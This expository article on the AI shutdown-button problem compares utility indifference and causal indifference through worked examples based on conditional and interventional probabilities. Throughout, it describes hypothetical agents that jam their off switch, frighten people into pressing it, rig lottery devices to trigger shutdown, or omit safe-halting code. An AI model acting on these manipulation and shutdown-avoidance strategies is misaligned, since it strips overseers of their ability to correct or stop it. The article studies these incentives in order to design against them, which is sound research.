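# Planning with interventional rather than conditional probabilities to remove manipulation incentives

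## Conditional, interventional and counterfactual probabilities

An agent that plans by maximising expected utility picks the action with the best average result, weighting each possible result by its probability. Such an agent has a reason to influence anything that affects its results, including things its designers want it to leave alone, such as its off switch, the program that computes its reward or its users' preferences. Researchers in AI safety have proposed remedies that change the probabilities the agent plans with. The agent scores its options in a causal model where something outside its control sets the protected variable, the one its designers want it to leave alone, so influencing that variable in reality adds nothing to the score. These proposals rely on the statistical distinction between observing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value.

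### The shutdown-button problem

Much of this work starts from a toy problem in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a paper on agents that accept correction from their programmers. An agent acts, sees whether people press a shutdown button, and then acts again. Its designers have written two utility functions, which assign a number to every course of events. The function u describes the agent's ordinary work, and the function v rewards shutting down. The designers want a button because they suspect that they may have got u wrong. The agent should pursue u if the button stays unpressed and v if people press it. It should neither prevent nor cause a press, and any successor agent, meaning a program that it builds or turns itself into, should also obey the button.

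By the time the agent chooses its last action it knows the state of the button, so the difficulty lies in the first action, a. Its expected utility is

EU(a) = P(unpressed if a) × u(a) + P(pressed if a) × v(a),

where u(a) and v(a) are the utilities the agent obtains after starting with a and then making the best of whichever state the button is in. The probabilities have to depend on the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* entry illustrates this with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass the exam, and wasted effort if he is going to fail, and who therefore does not study. He has forgotten that studying raises his chance of passing.

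An agent that does not make the student's mistake will notice that its actions change the chance of a press. Suppose that if it works normally, people press the button with probability 50 percent, and it earns 10 under u if they don't. It can instead spend some effort jamming the button, which rules out a press but reduces what it earns under u to 9. Or it can spend the same effort alarming people, which raises the chance of a press to 90 percent. Let c be the reward that v gives for shutting down.

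| First action | Chance of a press | Utility if unpressed | EU if c = 0 | EU if c = 10 | EU if c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 50% | 10 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Jam the button | 0% | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Alarm people | 90% | 9 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

A plain maximiser of u gets no more work done once people have switched it off, so it behaves as in the column for c = 0 and jams the button. With a reward of 20 for shutting down, the agent does best by frightening people into pressing. In both cases it has a manipulation incentive, meaning that it can gain expected utility by influencing the protected variable. Soares and colleagues proved both results in general. For any action that sacrifices some utility to make a press less likely, there is a reward low enough that the agent prefers the action, and the same holds for making a press more likely if the reward is high enough. They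 regard the high-reward case as potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach the button itself might deliberately cause harm to get people to press it.

With these numbers, the agent works normally if c is between 8 and 10.25. As manipulation gets easier, this safe range narrows towards the amount the agent could earn by carrying on, here 10. Designers will rarely know that amount when they build the agent, and it can change later. For example, an agent that wins a lottery after its designers have set c has far more to lose from a press. Utility indifference is an attempt to keep the balance by recalculating the compensation for each action.

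Soares and colleagues reject the seemingly easier approach of penalising deception or tampering, because an agent with a manipulation incentive has every reason to search for a trick that the penalties omit. They prefer an agent that never searches for one. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give an example closer to existing products, a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot might shape the conversation so that the user never asks to stop, or open a new chat window when the user does. The protected variable in this example is the user's request to stop.

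### Observing a value and setting it

The obvious way to read "if a" in the formula for expected utility is as a conditional probability. The conditional probability P(Y | X = x) is the probability that X = x and Y both hold, divided by the probability that X = x holds. It is the right quantity for inferring something about Y from an observed value of X, but it can be badly wrong for predicting what happens to Y when someone changes X. Showing how requires a causal model.

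A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed by a function from its direct causes and a noise term that represents everything the model leaves out. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) compares such a model to a computer program that draws the noise at random, applies the functions in order, and produces one sample case per run. The causal graph has an arrow to each variable from each of its direct causes, and in this setting it contains no loops.

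The operation do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. On the graph, this removes the arrows into X and keeps the arrows out of it. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) defines the interventional probability P(Y | do(X = x)) as the probability of Y in this modified model. The definition assumes that each function keeps working the same way unless someone intervenes on that function itself.

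The textbook's own example shows the two probabilities coming apart. In an invented population, E stands for regular exercise, W for being overweight and H for heart disease:

- E is 1 with probability 1/2, and otherwise 0.
- W is 0 if E = 1; if E = 0, it is 1 with probability 1/3.
- H is 0 if E = 1; if E = 0, it is 1 with probability 1/3, independently of W.

Exercise is a common cause of W and H, and there is no arrow between W and H. A member of this population has heart disease with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. If a doctor observes that a member is overweight, that member must not exercise, so P(H = 1 | W = 1) = 1/3. If somebody instead makes the whole population overweight, the line for W becomes W = 1 and the other two lines stay the same. Half the population still exercises, so P(H = 1 | do(W = 1)) = 1/6. The observation doubles the risk estimate because it reveals that the member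 does not exercise. The intervention leaves the estimate unchanged because it provides no information about exercise and, in this model, weight does not affect heart disease.

Statisticians call it confounding when the conditional and interventional probabilities differ. Correlation alone does not produce confounding. The textbook also describes a population in which weight influences exercise. Half of overweight people take up exercise, nobody else exercises, and a third of those who do not exercise develop heart disease. P(H = 1 | W = 1) and P(H = 1 | do(W = 1)) are both 1/6, because W and H have no common causes. A randomised trial makes the two probabilities agree by assigning treatment with a coin toss, so that nothing about the patients that might affect their recovery also influences whether they are treated.

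### What would have happened

Interventional probabilities describe a new case, with newly drawn noise, while a counterfactual describes a particular case that has already happened. If ε is the noise in that case, the counterfactual Y_x(ε) is the value Y would have taken, with the same ε, had X been x.

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* illustrates the difference with a driver who tosses a coin each morning to choose between two routes. Traffic is bad everywhere on half of all days. On the other days, a route is clear unless it has had an accident, which happens with probability 1/2 independently for each route. If the driver takes route 0, the road is therefore clear with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The counterfactual question is whether route 0 would have been clear on a morning when the driver took route 1 and got stuck.

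The answer takes three steps: abduction, action and prediction. Abduction updates the probabilities of the noise variables given what happened. Being stuck on route 1 is compatible with three equally likely cases: a good day with an accident there, a bad day with an accident there, and a bad day without one. The probability of a good day therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Action sets the route to 0 in the model. Prediction runs the model with the updated noise probabilities and gives 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The traffic jam was evidence of a bad day, which would have caused a jam on the other route too.

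Counterfactual probabilities require a more detailed causal model than interventional ones. An experimenter can estimate P(Y | do(X = x)) from a randomised trial, but cannot observe the same driver taking both routes on the same morning. Two models can have the same causal graph and the same interventional probabilities but different counterfactual ones. This matters for shutdown because, when an agent has jammed its shutdown button, a designer may want to know whether the same people would have pressed it if the agent had simply done its work. Answering this requires holding the people's judgement and mood fixed and changing only the agent's action.

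### The agent's action and the state of the button

Philosophers have long argued over which probability an agent should use for its own actions. Evidential decision theory uses the conditional probability of an outcome given the action, treating the action as something the agent is about to learn it has done. Causal decision theory uses the probability of the outcome if the agent brings the action about, and P(outcome | do(action)) is one way to formalize this. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* illustrates the difference with a Rolex: learning that you own one is good evidence that you are rich, but buying one makes you poorer. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only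 that box, and has left it empty otherwise. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, the conditional probabilities give an expected $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. But the choice cannot change what is already in the closed box. Under an intervention on the choice, the chance that the box contains the million is the same either way, so the expected payoff is $1,000 higher for taking both. Wolfgang Schwarz reports that Meek and Glymour concluded that the two camps disagree only about whether an act counts as an intervention, not about rational choice.

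The proposals for shutdown also intervene on a variable that the agent does not directly choose. Jessica Taylor's *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes an agent that combines expected u under do(unpressed) with expected v under do(pressed), using weights fixed beforehand. Carey and Everitt call this approach causal indifference. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* presents an idea from Chris Olah that covers other protected variables. For example, an agent could maximise its reward signal while ignoring any effect that runs through the source code of the program that determines the reward.

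When the designers intervene on the button, they in effect give the agent the student's mistake deliberately, but only for that variable. In the agent's edited causal model, no arrow runs from its action to the button, so jamming is wasted effort whether or not the button will be pressed. The agent still plans correctly for everything else its actions affect.

Applying do() to the shutdown button needs a different justification from the one causal decision theorists give for applying it to the agent's own action. An agent does set its own action, so a model in which something outside sets it can still describe the action's consequences correctly. But the agent can influence the button, and the edited model denies this. The designers adopt that model for the behaviour it produces, whether or not it is accurate. In the comments on *a shutdown problem proposal*, a later design of the same kind,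 one contributor plays down the difference, remarking that causal decision theorists in general act as though they believed an altered model. That is fair for the agent's own choice, where the alteration need not make the model wrong about consequences, but it does not remove the difference in the case of the button.

An agent can also intervene on its own action but only condition on the button. It then compares actions by E[u | do(a), unpressed], the average of u over the futures in which it does a and nobody presses the button. If it intervenes on the button as well, it uses E[u | do(a), do(unpressed)]. When Soares and colleagues worked through utility indifference, they found that their agent maximised the conditional version and that this gave it new reasons to interfere with the button.

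## Why conditioning on the button state rewards manipulation

Utility indifference gives the agent extra utility when it is shut down, recalculated so that it always matches the utility the agent would lose from a button press. This removes both incentives in the shutdown problem as first posed. But the agent still chooses actions by a conditional probability, which it can improve by rigging the button.

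### Armstrong's compensation

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the method with the example of a person who sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint that it is turning against people. A capable AI that planned to defect would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. If it valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully, it would most likely leave the detonator alone, because seizing it would only add a step that could go wrong. To give destruction the same utility as defection directly, designers would have to know the utility of defection, and if they knew that, they would simply set it very low. Armstrong therefore wanted a method that works on a utility function nobody fully understands.

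He ties the explosion to a random event such as a quantum measurement. Say that the explosives go off if it comes out 1 and stay intact if it comes out 0. Consider all the futures that share the same history h up to the measurement. Where the result is 0, the agent receives its ordinary utility u. Where the result is 1, it receives

u − E[u | 1, h] + E[u | 0, h].

The subtraction removes the average value of being blown up after that history, and the addition replaces it with the average value of surviving. If survival is worth 100 on average and destruction 0, every future with an explosion gains 100. Survival and destruction then both average 100, so changing the odds of an explosion no longer changes expected utility. All futures with an explosion and the same history receive the same correction, so the agent still ranks them in the same order.

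The agent becomes indifferent to this one event and keeps the rest of its preferences. It would still have reason not to alarm the person with the detonator, who might know another way to stop it, such as calling the power plant.

### The version for a shutdown button

Soares and colleagues adapted the method to a button press, which depends on what the agent does in a way that a quantum measurement does not. Their agent maximises a combined utility function, here called w:

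- If the button stays unpressed, w = u.
- If someone presses it, w = v + f(a), where f(a) = E[u | unpressed; a] − E[v | pressed; a].

E[u | unpressed; a] is short for E[u | do(a), unpressed]. The compensation f(a) adds the utility the agent would have expected from carrying on and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Both expectations depend on the agent's last action, which it chooses by maximising w. The definition is still not circular, because f(a) is fixed by the time the agent makes that choice, and adding a constant to v does not change which action is best under v. For the same reason, an agent that sees the button pressed does shut down.

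The expected value of w for a first action a follows in four steps.

1. Split the futures by the state of the button: E[w; a] = P(unpressed; a) × E[w | unpressed; a] + P(pressed; a) × E[w | pressed; a].
2. In the unpressed futures w is just u, so E[w | unpressed; a] = E[u | unpressed; a].
3. In the pressed futures, E[w | pressed; a] = E[v | pressed; a] + E[u | unpressed; a] − E[v | pressed; a]. The two terms in v cancel and leave E[u | unpressed; a].
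4. Both halves now have the same average, and the two probabilities add up to 1. Therefore E[w; a] = E[u | unpressed; a].

The chance of a press and v no longer appear in the expression. In the example where normal work earns 10 under u, and jamming the button or alarming people earns 9, the three actions score 10, 9 and 9 whatever reward c the designers attach to shutting down. The compensation for working normally is 10 if c is 0 and −10 if c is 20, so a press leaves the agent with 10 in both cases, and it works normally. Soares and colleagues proved that, in general, the agent will not sacrifice any amount of E[u | unpressed; a] to make a press more or less likely.

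The derivation requires both button states to be possible. If an action makes a press certain, E[u | unpressed; a] is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Armstrong recognized the same problem in his own version, and it was one of his two reasons for recommending a quantum measurement over an event whose result the agent might work out in advance. The other was that the probability of a quantum result stays constant.

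Before it sees the button, then, the agent behaves exactly like a maximiser of u that is certain nobody will press it. Carey and Everitt describe it in much the same way. An agent that expects no press has no reason to jam the button. But this agent gets its certainty by conditioning, which means that it averages over the futures in which the button stays unpressed, and its own actions affect which futures those are.

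### The lottery device

Suppose the agent can either do its ordinary work and earn 10, or drop the work and buy a lottery ticket that has a one-in-a-million chance of earning 1,000 and otherwise earns nothing. If it buys the ticket, it can also build a device that presses the shutdown button unless the ticket wins. As before, people press the button half the time, whatever the agent does.

| Plan | Chance of a press | Chance of winning | Chance of winning, given no press | E[u \| unpressed; a] |
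|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 50% | none | none | 10 |
| Ticket alone | 50% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| Ticket and device | over 99.9999% | 1 in 1,000,000 | certain | 1,000 |

The device doesn't change the ticket's odds. It presses the button whenever the ticket loses, so an average over only the futures without a press includes only wins. The agent therefore values the device 100 times as much as honest work, and almost certainly ends up switched off with a worthless ticket. When the device presses the button, f(a) credits the agent with the 1,000 it would have expected had there been no press. People who work on the problem call such a device an infinite improbability drive, after the spaceship engine in Douglas Adams's novels, because the agent acts as if it could make unlikely things happen. Setting the button to "unpressed" from outside would leave the ticket's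 odds at one in a million.

Soares and colleagues give a less extreme example with a coin worth 10 if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin scores 5, but building a small arm that presses the button on tails scores 10. They compare this to "managing the news", the philosopher David Lewis's criticism of evidential decision theory. The agent ensures that an unpressed button means the coin landed heads, as though that made heads more likely.

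The agent can also have an incentive to prevent presses. If an arm already presses the button on heads, the agent gains by removing it. Likewise, an agent that expects its programmers to shut it down after some great success, as measured by a utility function they do not trust, gains by changing that habit. An agent that cannot reach its own button can commit itself to doing something destructive whenever events disappoint it, so that people press the button in exactly those cases. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* describes several attempted fixes that fail in different ways, reproducing an account from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Fallenstein worked on the problem. The last fix amounts to making the AI believe that nobody can ever press the button, which gives it a reason to terrify its user after every setback so that the user presses the button.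 The designers had introduced compensation partly to prevent this behavior.

How much this matters in practice depends on how easily an agent can tie the button to other events. A device made of a coin and an arm is fairly harmless, but the gain from such a device grows with the value of the best outcome and does not shrink as that outcome becomes less likely. A capable agent therefore always has a reason to look for gambles that are unlikely to succeed but would be very valuable, and for ways to get itself switched off when they fail.

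### Changing the weights

The compensated agent in effect gives the unpressed futures a weight of 1 and the pressed futures a weight of 0. A designer might hope to do better by giving each state of the button some fixed weight, so that the agent prepares for both. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopedia article on these proposals, examines a rule with weights of 75 and 25 percent:

0.75 × E[u | unpressed; a] + 0.25 × E[v | pressed; a].

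Because the weights are fixed, the agent has no reason to make a press more or less likely for its own sake, but it can still choose which events coincide with a press. Suppose an asteroid will hit the Earth with probability 99 percent. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. The asteroid then never strikes in futures where the button isn't pressed, so the rule assigns the strike a probability of 25 percent, the weight on a press. If the agent instead committed to pressing the button if and only if its lottery ticket lost, the rule would assign winning a probability of 75 percent.

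In Jessica Taylor's example, a button switches an agent's goal from making paperclips to making staples. The agent draws between 1 and 10 units of resources, with each number equally likely, then decides whether to press the button, and then makes one object from each unit. Its score is the average of two expectations, weighted equally: the number of staples it makes given that the button is pressed, and the number of paperclips it makes given that it isn't. If the agent decides by tossing a coin, both expectations are 5.5, so it scores 5.5. If it presses only when it draws 10, it makes 10 staples when it presses and an average of 5 paperclips when it doesn't, so it scores 7.5. The agent still makes 5.5 objects on average, but its score rises because the rule counts a draw of 10 as if it happened half the time, when it happens one time in ten.

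The weights could also come from the agent's own beliefs. Stuart Armstrong's *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* offers a general recipe for making an agent ignore its influence over some variable B. An ordinary agent weights each value b by P(b | a, e), its probability given the action a and the background evidence e. Armstrong's recipe replaces this with P(b | e), which does not depend on the action under consideration, and leaves the rest of the calculation alone. For the shutdown button the score becomes

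P(unpressed | e) × E[u | unpressed; a, e] + P(pressed | e) × E[v | pressed; a, e].

This looks like cutting the arrow from the action to the button in the causal graph. A comment posted under the note three years later shows that the cut is incomplete. Suppose the agent enters a lottery and has the button pressed if it loses. P(b | e) stays the same, but the agent has now won in every future where the button is unpressed. With weights of one half and the numbers above, the lottery plan scores 500 and ordinary work scores 5, each plus half the value of shutting down. The recipe stops the action from changing the weight on each button state, but when the agent evaluates a plan within each state, it can still infer from the button whether its ticket won.

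An earlier objection to the same method was that computing P(b | e) requires the agent to assume how it would otherwise act, and this assumption may have little to do with its real behaviour. If the assumed behaviour is random, people might never press the button in response to it. The real agent would then be confident that no press was coming, and would make no effort to check whether one had come.

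One could instead require the weights to match the true probabilities under the plan the agent settles on. When Arbital applies this to the asteroid example, the agent starts from a 10 percent chance of a press and decides to press if and only if the asteroid strikes. That makes the true chance of a press 99 percent, so the futures with the asteroid now get most of the weight. The agent then switches to pressing if and only if the asteroid misses. This drops the chance of a press to 1 percent and makes the original plan look best again, so the agent never settles on a plan whose true probabilities match its weights.

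### A random failure of the signal

Armstrong's original proposal does not condition on the press at all. Applied to a shutdown button, it has the signal travel from the button to the agent along a wire that, very rarely and at random, fails to transmit. The agent switches to v only if someone presses the button and the signal gets through. The compensation then compares two kinds of future that both contain a press:

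- If the button stays unpressed or the signal fails, w = u.
- If someone presses and the signal gets through, w = v − E[v | pressed, delivered; a] + E[u | pressed, failed; a].

By the same cancellation as before, the pressed futures now average E[u | pressed, failed; a], and the whole score is

P(unpressed; a) × E[u | unpressed; a] + P(pressed; a) × E[u | pressed, failed; a].

The agent still acts as though it will never have to switch to v, but it now counts the losing tickets again. When the lottery device presses the button, the agent calculates what it would earn if the signal failed. It would keep pursuing u with a losing ticket and earn nothing. The plan therefore scores 0.001, the same as the ticket alone, and the agent goes back to working, which earns 10.

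This escape works only if the agent can't affect the randomness. An agent that can tamper with the wire will make sure that someone presses the button, and rig the wire so that the signal fails only if the ticket wins. The ticket then wins in every future where the signal fails, and the plan scores 1,000 again. If nothing the agent does affects the wire, learning that the signal failed gives no information about the ticket. Conditioning on the failure then gives the same probabilities as causing it from outside. The same is true of treatment in a medical trial that assigns it by coin toss. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) calls an event "unriggable" if its expected probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows, and builds its methods for combining rewards on such events.

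That paper's example is a robot that gives wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later earns rewards for serving drinks to people who wear them. A robot that maximises the sum of its rewards gives everybody a wristband. One of the paper's remedies uses the identity checks that human staff carry out on a randomly chosen 1 percent of visitors. The robot's reward for serving drinks then depends on the results of these checks, which it cannot influence, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes to be adults.

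Another way to block the lottery device is to calculate the compensation later. In the version by Soares and colleagues, f(a) depends only on the first action, so an agent with a losing ticket still receives the value of a winning one. If the compensation used everything the agent knew at the moment of the press, that agent would receive only what it could still earn. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) also attributes the manipulation to correction terms that go back one step in time before computing expected utility. The paper simulates an agent that makes cars and can take a gamble with a button-pressing arm attached. Winning yields 20 cars, twice the normal number, while losing yields none and makes the arm press the button. An agent that was indifferent to the press failed the requirement not to cause presses when its chance of winning was one half or more. Since one half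 is the break-even point in cars, the agent failed because it was indifferent to the press, not because it overestimated its chance of winning. The conditional formula would score the gamble at 20 cars for any chance of winning above zero.

However, an agent can still exploit late compensation by arranging not to learn relevant facts. Taylor describes an agent that builds a successor and then goes to sleep. The successor draws between 1 and 10 resources, and presses the button if it draws 5 or fewer. It makes one paperclip per resource if the button is unpressed and 42 staples otherwise. The sleeping agent never learns the draw, so its compensation for a press is based on the average unpressed future, where the successor has drawn between 6 and 10. The plan therefore scores 8, against 5.5 for a successor that always makes paperclips. The random signal failure removes this advantage, assuming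 that the successor makes paperclips from what it has drawn when the signal fails. The pressed futures then count for 3 paperclips, the average of the low draws, so the plan scores half of 8 plus half of 3, or 5.5, the same as always making paperclips.

In Armstrong's version, the agent still plans as if an extremely unlikely failure were certain, so it will accept bets that it is almost sure to lose.

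### No reason to keep the button working

Soares and colleagues also found a fault in utility indifference that doesn't involve luck. They imagine the agent starting a construction project and writing the software that will control the heavy machinery. The agent could make the machines halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button. Suppose this takes a little extra time, which lowers the project's value under u from 10 to 9.99. Suppose also that v assigns 0 to a clean shutdown and −1,000,000 to one in which the machines keep running.

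With the halting code, a press gives the agent 0 from v and compensation of 9.99. Without it, a press gives the agent −1,000,000 from v and compensation of 1,000,010. The agent therefore scores higher without the code, 10 rather than 9.99, even when someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that it makes this choice however small the saving and however large the damage. The compensation subtracts whatever the agent expects from v, so it fully offsets any harm the agent does to its own ability to shut down. Arbital cites this in support of the rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

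The same reasoning applies when the agent rewrites its own code or builds successors. Arbital adds that fixing the size of the compensation in advance does not easily solve the problem, since the agent would then disapprove of later versions of itself that used a different figure. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a cruder scheme with a similar weakness, in which the agent's reward for shutting down equals what it would have expected to receive once it had reached the point where someone could press the button. Such an agent may still avoid reaching that point, or turn itself into an agent without a button. If it can put the button's parts or computing power to slightly better use, it will. *‘Indifference’ methods* acknowledges a related weakness in its corrective rewards, which is that an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting them.

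Soares and colleagues write that a version Armstrong had not yet published does preserve shutdown behaviour. The random signal failure does not seem to be enough to achieve this, because v cancels out of the formula above just as it does out of theirs. In 2010, Armstrong expected a self-improving AI with a corrected utility function to replace that function only with others that were also indifferent, but he warned that this was not automatic and that the AI might undermine the correction in other ways.

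Carey and Everitt list what must be true for utility indifference to keep people in control. If the agent acts as if no shutdown request will come, the user must remain vigilant, meaning that the user requests shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse. The agent must still be able to obey, whatever it has done by then. Every instruction must have some chance of being given, and shutting down must never leave the user worse off than a neutral outcome. The requirement that the agent still be able to obey excludes the construction project by assumption, because an agent that has already built machines without halting code cannot obey in full.

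Soares and colleagues thought that some form of counterfactual reasoning might solve the lottery device problem. They considered the neglect of the button harder to fix, because it follows from their reasonable-sounding requirement that the agent behave exactly like a maximiser of u until someone presses the button. A true maximiser of u would put no resources into maintaining an off switch, so the designers have to specify how much ordinary work the agent should give up to keep the switch working. Requiring the agent to do whatever it takes is also unsafe, since it might then pour its resources into repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

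## Setting the button state by intervention

Causal indifference scores a first action by how it would turn out in two imagined futures. In one, something outside the agent's control keeps the button up, and in the other it pushes the button down. The agent picks the action a that maximises

q × E[u | do(a), do(unpressed)] + (1 − q) × E[v | do(a), do(pressed)],

where q is a weight between 0 and 1 that does not depend on a. Arbital's rule with weights of 75 and 25 percent looks almost the same, but it conditions on the state of the button, while this rule intervenes on it.

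Jessica Taylor wrote up the proposal in May 2016 along with two objections: the agent accepts losing bets, and it has reason to stop people from resisting by other means if the button fails. The idea is older. Soares, under the user name So8res, had announced his paper with colleagues in a web forum post, *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)* (So8res, 2014). A commenter called lackofcheese responded by suggesting an agent that chooses its first action as though it will have to shut down with some fixed probability, whatever it observes. Soares replied that his group had recently found something similar and that a causal intervention on the button would achieve it.

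### A die that decides the button

Taylor also described a physical version. Before anyone can press the button, a three-sided die is rolled where the agent cannot see it. With a tiny probability ε, the die shows a, and a hidden mechanism keeps the button up even if someone pushes it. With the same probability, it shows b, and the mechanism pushes the button down. Otherwise the die comes up blank, and the button goes down only if someone pushes it. The agent's utility is q × u if the die shows a, (1 − q) × v if it shows b, and zero if it is blank.

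The agent gets no utility when the die lands blank, which it almost always does, so the agent plans only for the two rare outcomes in which the die alone decides the button's state. Because the agent cannot affect the die, conditioning on its result is equivalent to intervening, as with Armstrong's unreliable wire. The agent's expected utility is therefore ε times the score above.

Once the time for pressing has passed, the agent looks at the button. If the button is down, the die cannot have shown a, so the agent can only gain utility through v, and it maximises v. Most likely the die was blank and a person pushed the button, but the agent then gets no utility whatever it does, so that case doesn't affect its choice. The die has to stay hidden because an agent that saw a blank would have no reason to prefer one action over another, and so no reason to shut down.

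The weight q sets how much the agent plans for being left on. If q is very close to 1, the agent plans almost as if no press will come, which is a variant of utility indifference. If q is one half, it plans equally for both states. So8res pointed out that q and the scale of v are a single choice, since doubling every value of v has the same effect as doubling the weight on a press relative to the weight on no press.

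### What the agent gains and loses

The table shows the scores for the earlier examples when q is one half. A clean shutdown is worth 0 under v, and a shutdown that leaves heavy machinery running is worth −1,000,000.

| First action | u if the button is held up | v if the button is held down | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Jam the button | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Alarm people | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
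| Lottery ticket alone | 0.001 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Ticket and device | 0.001 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Build machines with halting code | 9.99 | 0 | 4.995 |
| Build machines without it | 10 | −1,000,000 | −499,995 |

The lottery device no longer adds anything to the ticket. In the first imagined future, the button stays up even when the ticket loses and the device tries to press it, so the chance of winning remains one in a million. Jamming the button and alarming people don't help either, because both take effort and neither can change the button's state in either future. If a clean shutdown were worth c instead of 0, the first six scores would all rise by c/2 and keep their order.

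Taylor's agent that pressed its button only after drawing ten units of resources also loses its advantage. Each expectation is now 5.5 objects, no matter what rule the agent uses to decide when to press. In the comments on *Double indifference is better indifference*, a forum post about compensatory rewards, the only remedy Taylor could offer for this kind of manipulation was to replace the conditional with an intervention.

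The last two rows show a second improvement over utility indifference, where v cancelled and the agent therefore left out the halting code. Here v does not cancel, and one of the two futures always contains a press, so the agent writes the code. With these numbers, it writes the code whenever the weight on a press is above roughly one in 100 million. At a weight of exactly zero, it leaves the code out.

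How much work the agent gives up for a safe shutdown therefore depends on the relative size of u and v, which lackofcheese saw as a problem because the decisions with the most at stake under u are also the most dangerous. An agent convinced that it must take over the world to save it might build an army of subagents and decide that making them obey the button was not worth the added risk of failure. Scaling up v would prevent this, but v would then dominate small everyday decisions. He proposed a v that penalises large failures to shut down far more heavily than small ones, though this function would be harder for the designers to write.

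Preparing for both states also makes the agent slow to commit. Suppose its goal is to make paperclips if the button stays up and staples if someone presses it. It can bend its wire into 10 paperclips now, or wait until the button has settled and make 9 of whichever object matches the button's state. With q at one half, acting now scores 5 and waiting scores 9. If people actually press the button only 1 percent of the time, acting now would have earned 9.9 on average, so the agent gives up 0.9 on average for flexibility it rarely needs. Taylor expected such an agent to collect resources before the button settles and put off important decisions until afterwards.

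An agent with no incentive to interfere with the button can still do so by accident. Another commenter under Soares's announcement imagined programmers who press the button with a remote-controlled robotic arm, and an agent that dismantles the arm to make paperclips from the metal. The example was aimed at utility indifference, but it also applies to causal indifference. The arm acts before the button in the chain of causes, and in both imagined futures the button takes its state without the arm, so the agent values the arm only as metal. Causal indifference does give the agent a reason to maintain whatever a safe shutdown requires after the button is pressed, such as the halting code, but no reason to maintain anything people need in order to press the button.

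### Taking the odds from the agent's own behaviour

Fixing q at one half makes the agent plan as if the button will be pressed half the time, even if people rarely press it. Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, which formalises an idea of Chris Olah's, instead bases the probability of a press on what the agent actually does. The method applies to any protected variable B.

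Let d be the probabilities with which the agent picks its actions, and let d′ be an alternative set of probabilities. The score of d′ against d is the average utility that results from the following steps:

1. Draw an action A from d.
2. Let A determine B as it would in reality, by drawing B from P(B | do(A)).
3. Draw a second action A′ from d′, independently of A.
4. Set B from outside to the value from step 2, and draw the outcome C from P(C | do(A′), do(B)).

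The agent's behaviour d is a solution if no alternative d′ scores higher when the odds of B are fixed at those d produces. Because the odds stay fixed when the agent considers alternatives, it cannot gain by influencing B. At a solution, these odds are also correct, because the agent follows d. A solution always exists by Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which mathematicians also use to prove that games have Nash equilibria. Software that finds Nash equilibria can find a solution, but in most practical cases the calculation would be very hard.

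One commenter gave a small example in which an agent outputs 0 or 1 and an opponent sees the output and copies it. The agent earns 1 if the two outputs differ and 0 otherwise, so it always earns 0. But an agent that always outputs 0 will calculate that, with the opponent's output held at 0, it would do better to output 1, and the reverse is true if it always outputs 1. The only solution is to toss a coin. The agent then calculates an expected utility of one half but still earns 0.

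Taylor's example has a shutdown button and an agent with four possible actions. If the button stays up, the agent's reward is the number of paperclips it makes. If the button goes down, the agent is rewarded for shutting down.

| Action | Real state of the button | Utility if unpressed | Utility if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shut down at once | unpressed | 0 | 10 |
| 2. Press the button, then shut down | pressed | 0 | 5 |
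| 3. Make 10 paperclips, which leads people to press | pressed | 10 | 0 |
| 4. Destroy the button, then make 9 paperclips | unpressed | 9 | 0 |

No single action is a solution. If the agent always shuts down at once, the button stays up, and with the button held up the agent would do better to make 10 paperclips. If it always makes 10 paperclips, people press the button, and with the button held down the agent would do better to shut down at once. Pressing the button fails in the same way because action 1 does better, and destroying it fails because action 3 does better.

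The solution mixes actions 1 and 3. Let p be the chance that the agent makes 10 paperclips, which is also the chance that people press the button. Shutting down at once scores 10p and making paperclips scores 10(1 − p), so the agent is indifferent between them when p is one half. Both then score 5, while pressing the button scores 2.5 and destroying it scores 4.5. The objective therefore removes both kinds of manipulation, but the resulting policy is useless. The agent shuts down unasked half the time and otherwise makes the paperclips that cause people to press the button, so its real utility is always 0.

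The second game lasts ten steps. At each step the agent can make a paperclip, press the button, destroy the button, or shut down for the rest of the game. Once the agent has made eight paperclips, people press the button unless the agent has destroyed it. The agent can see the press. It earns one unit per paperclip if nobody presses the button, or one unit for each step it spends switched off if somebody does.

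Taylor proposed a solution in which the agent makes seven paperclips half the time and eight the other half, and then shuts down. People press the button in half of the cases, and the agent calculates an expected utility of 5. The discussion below Taylor's post showed that this behaviour was not a solution, because with the same odds the agent can do better by making eight paperclips, looking at the button, and shutting down only if it is down. That yields 10 paperclips if the button is up and two steps switched off if it is down, for an average utility of 6.

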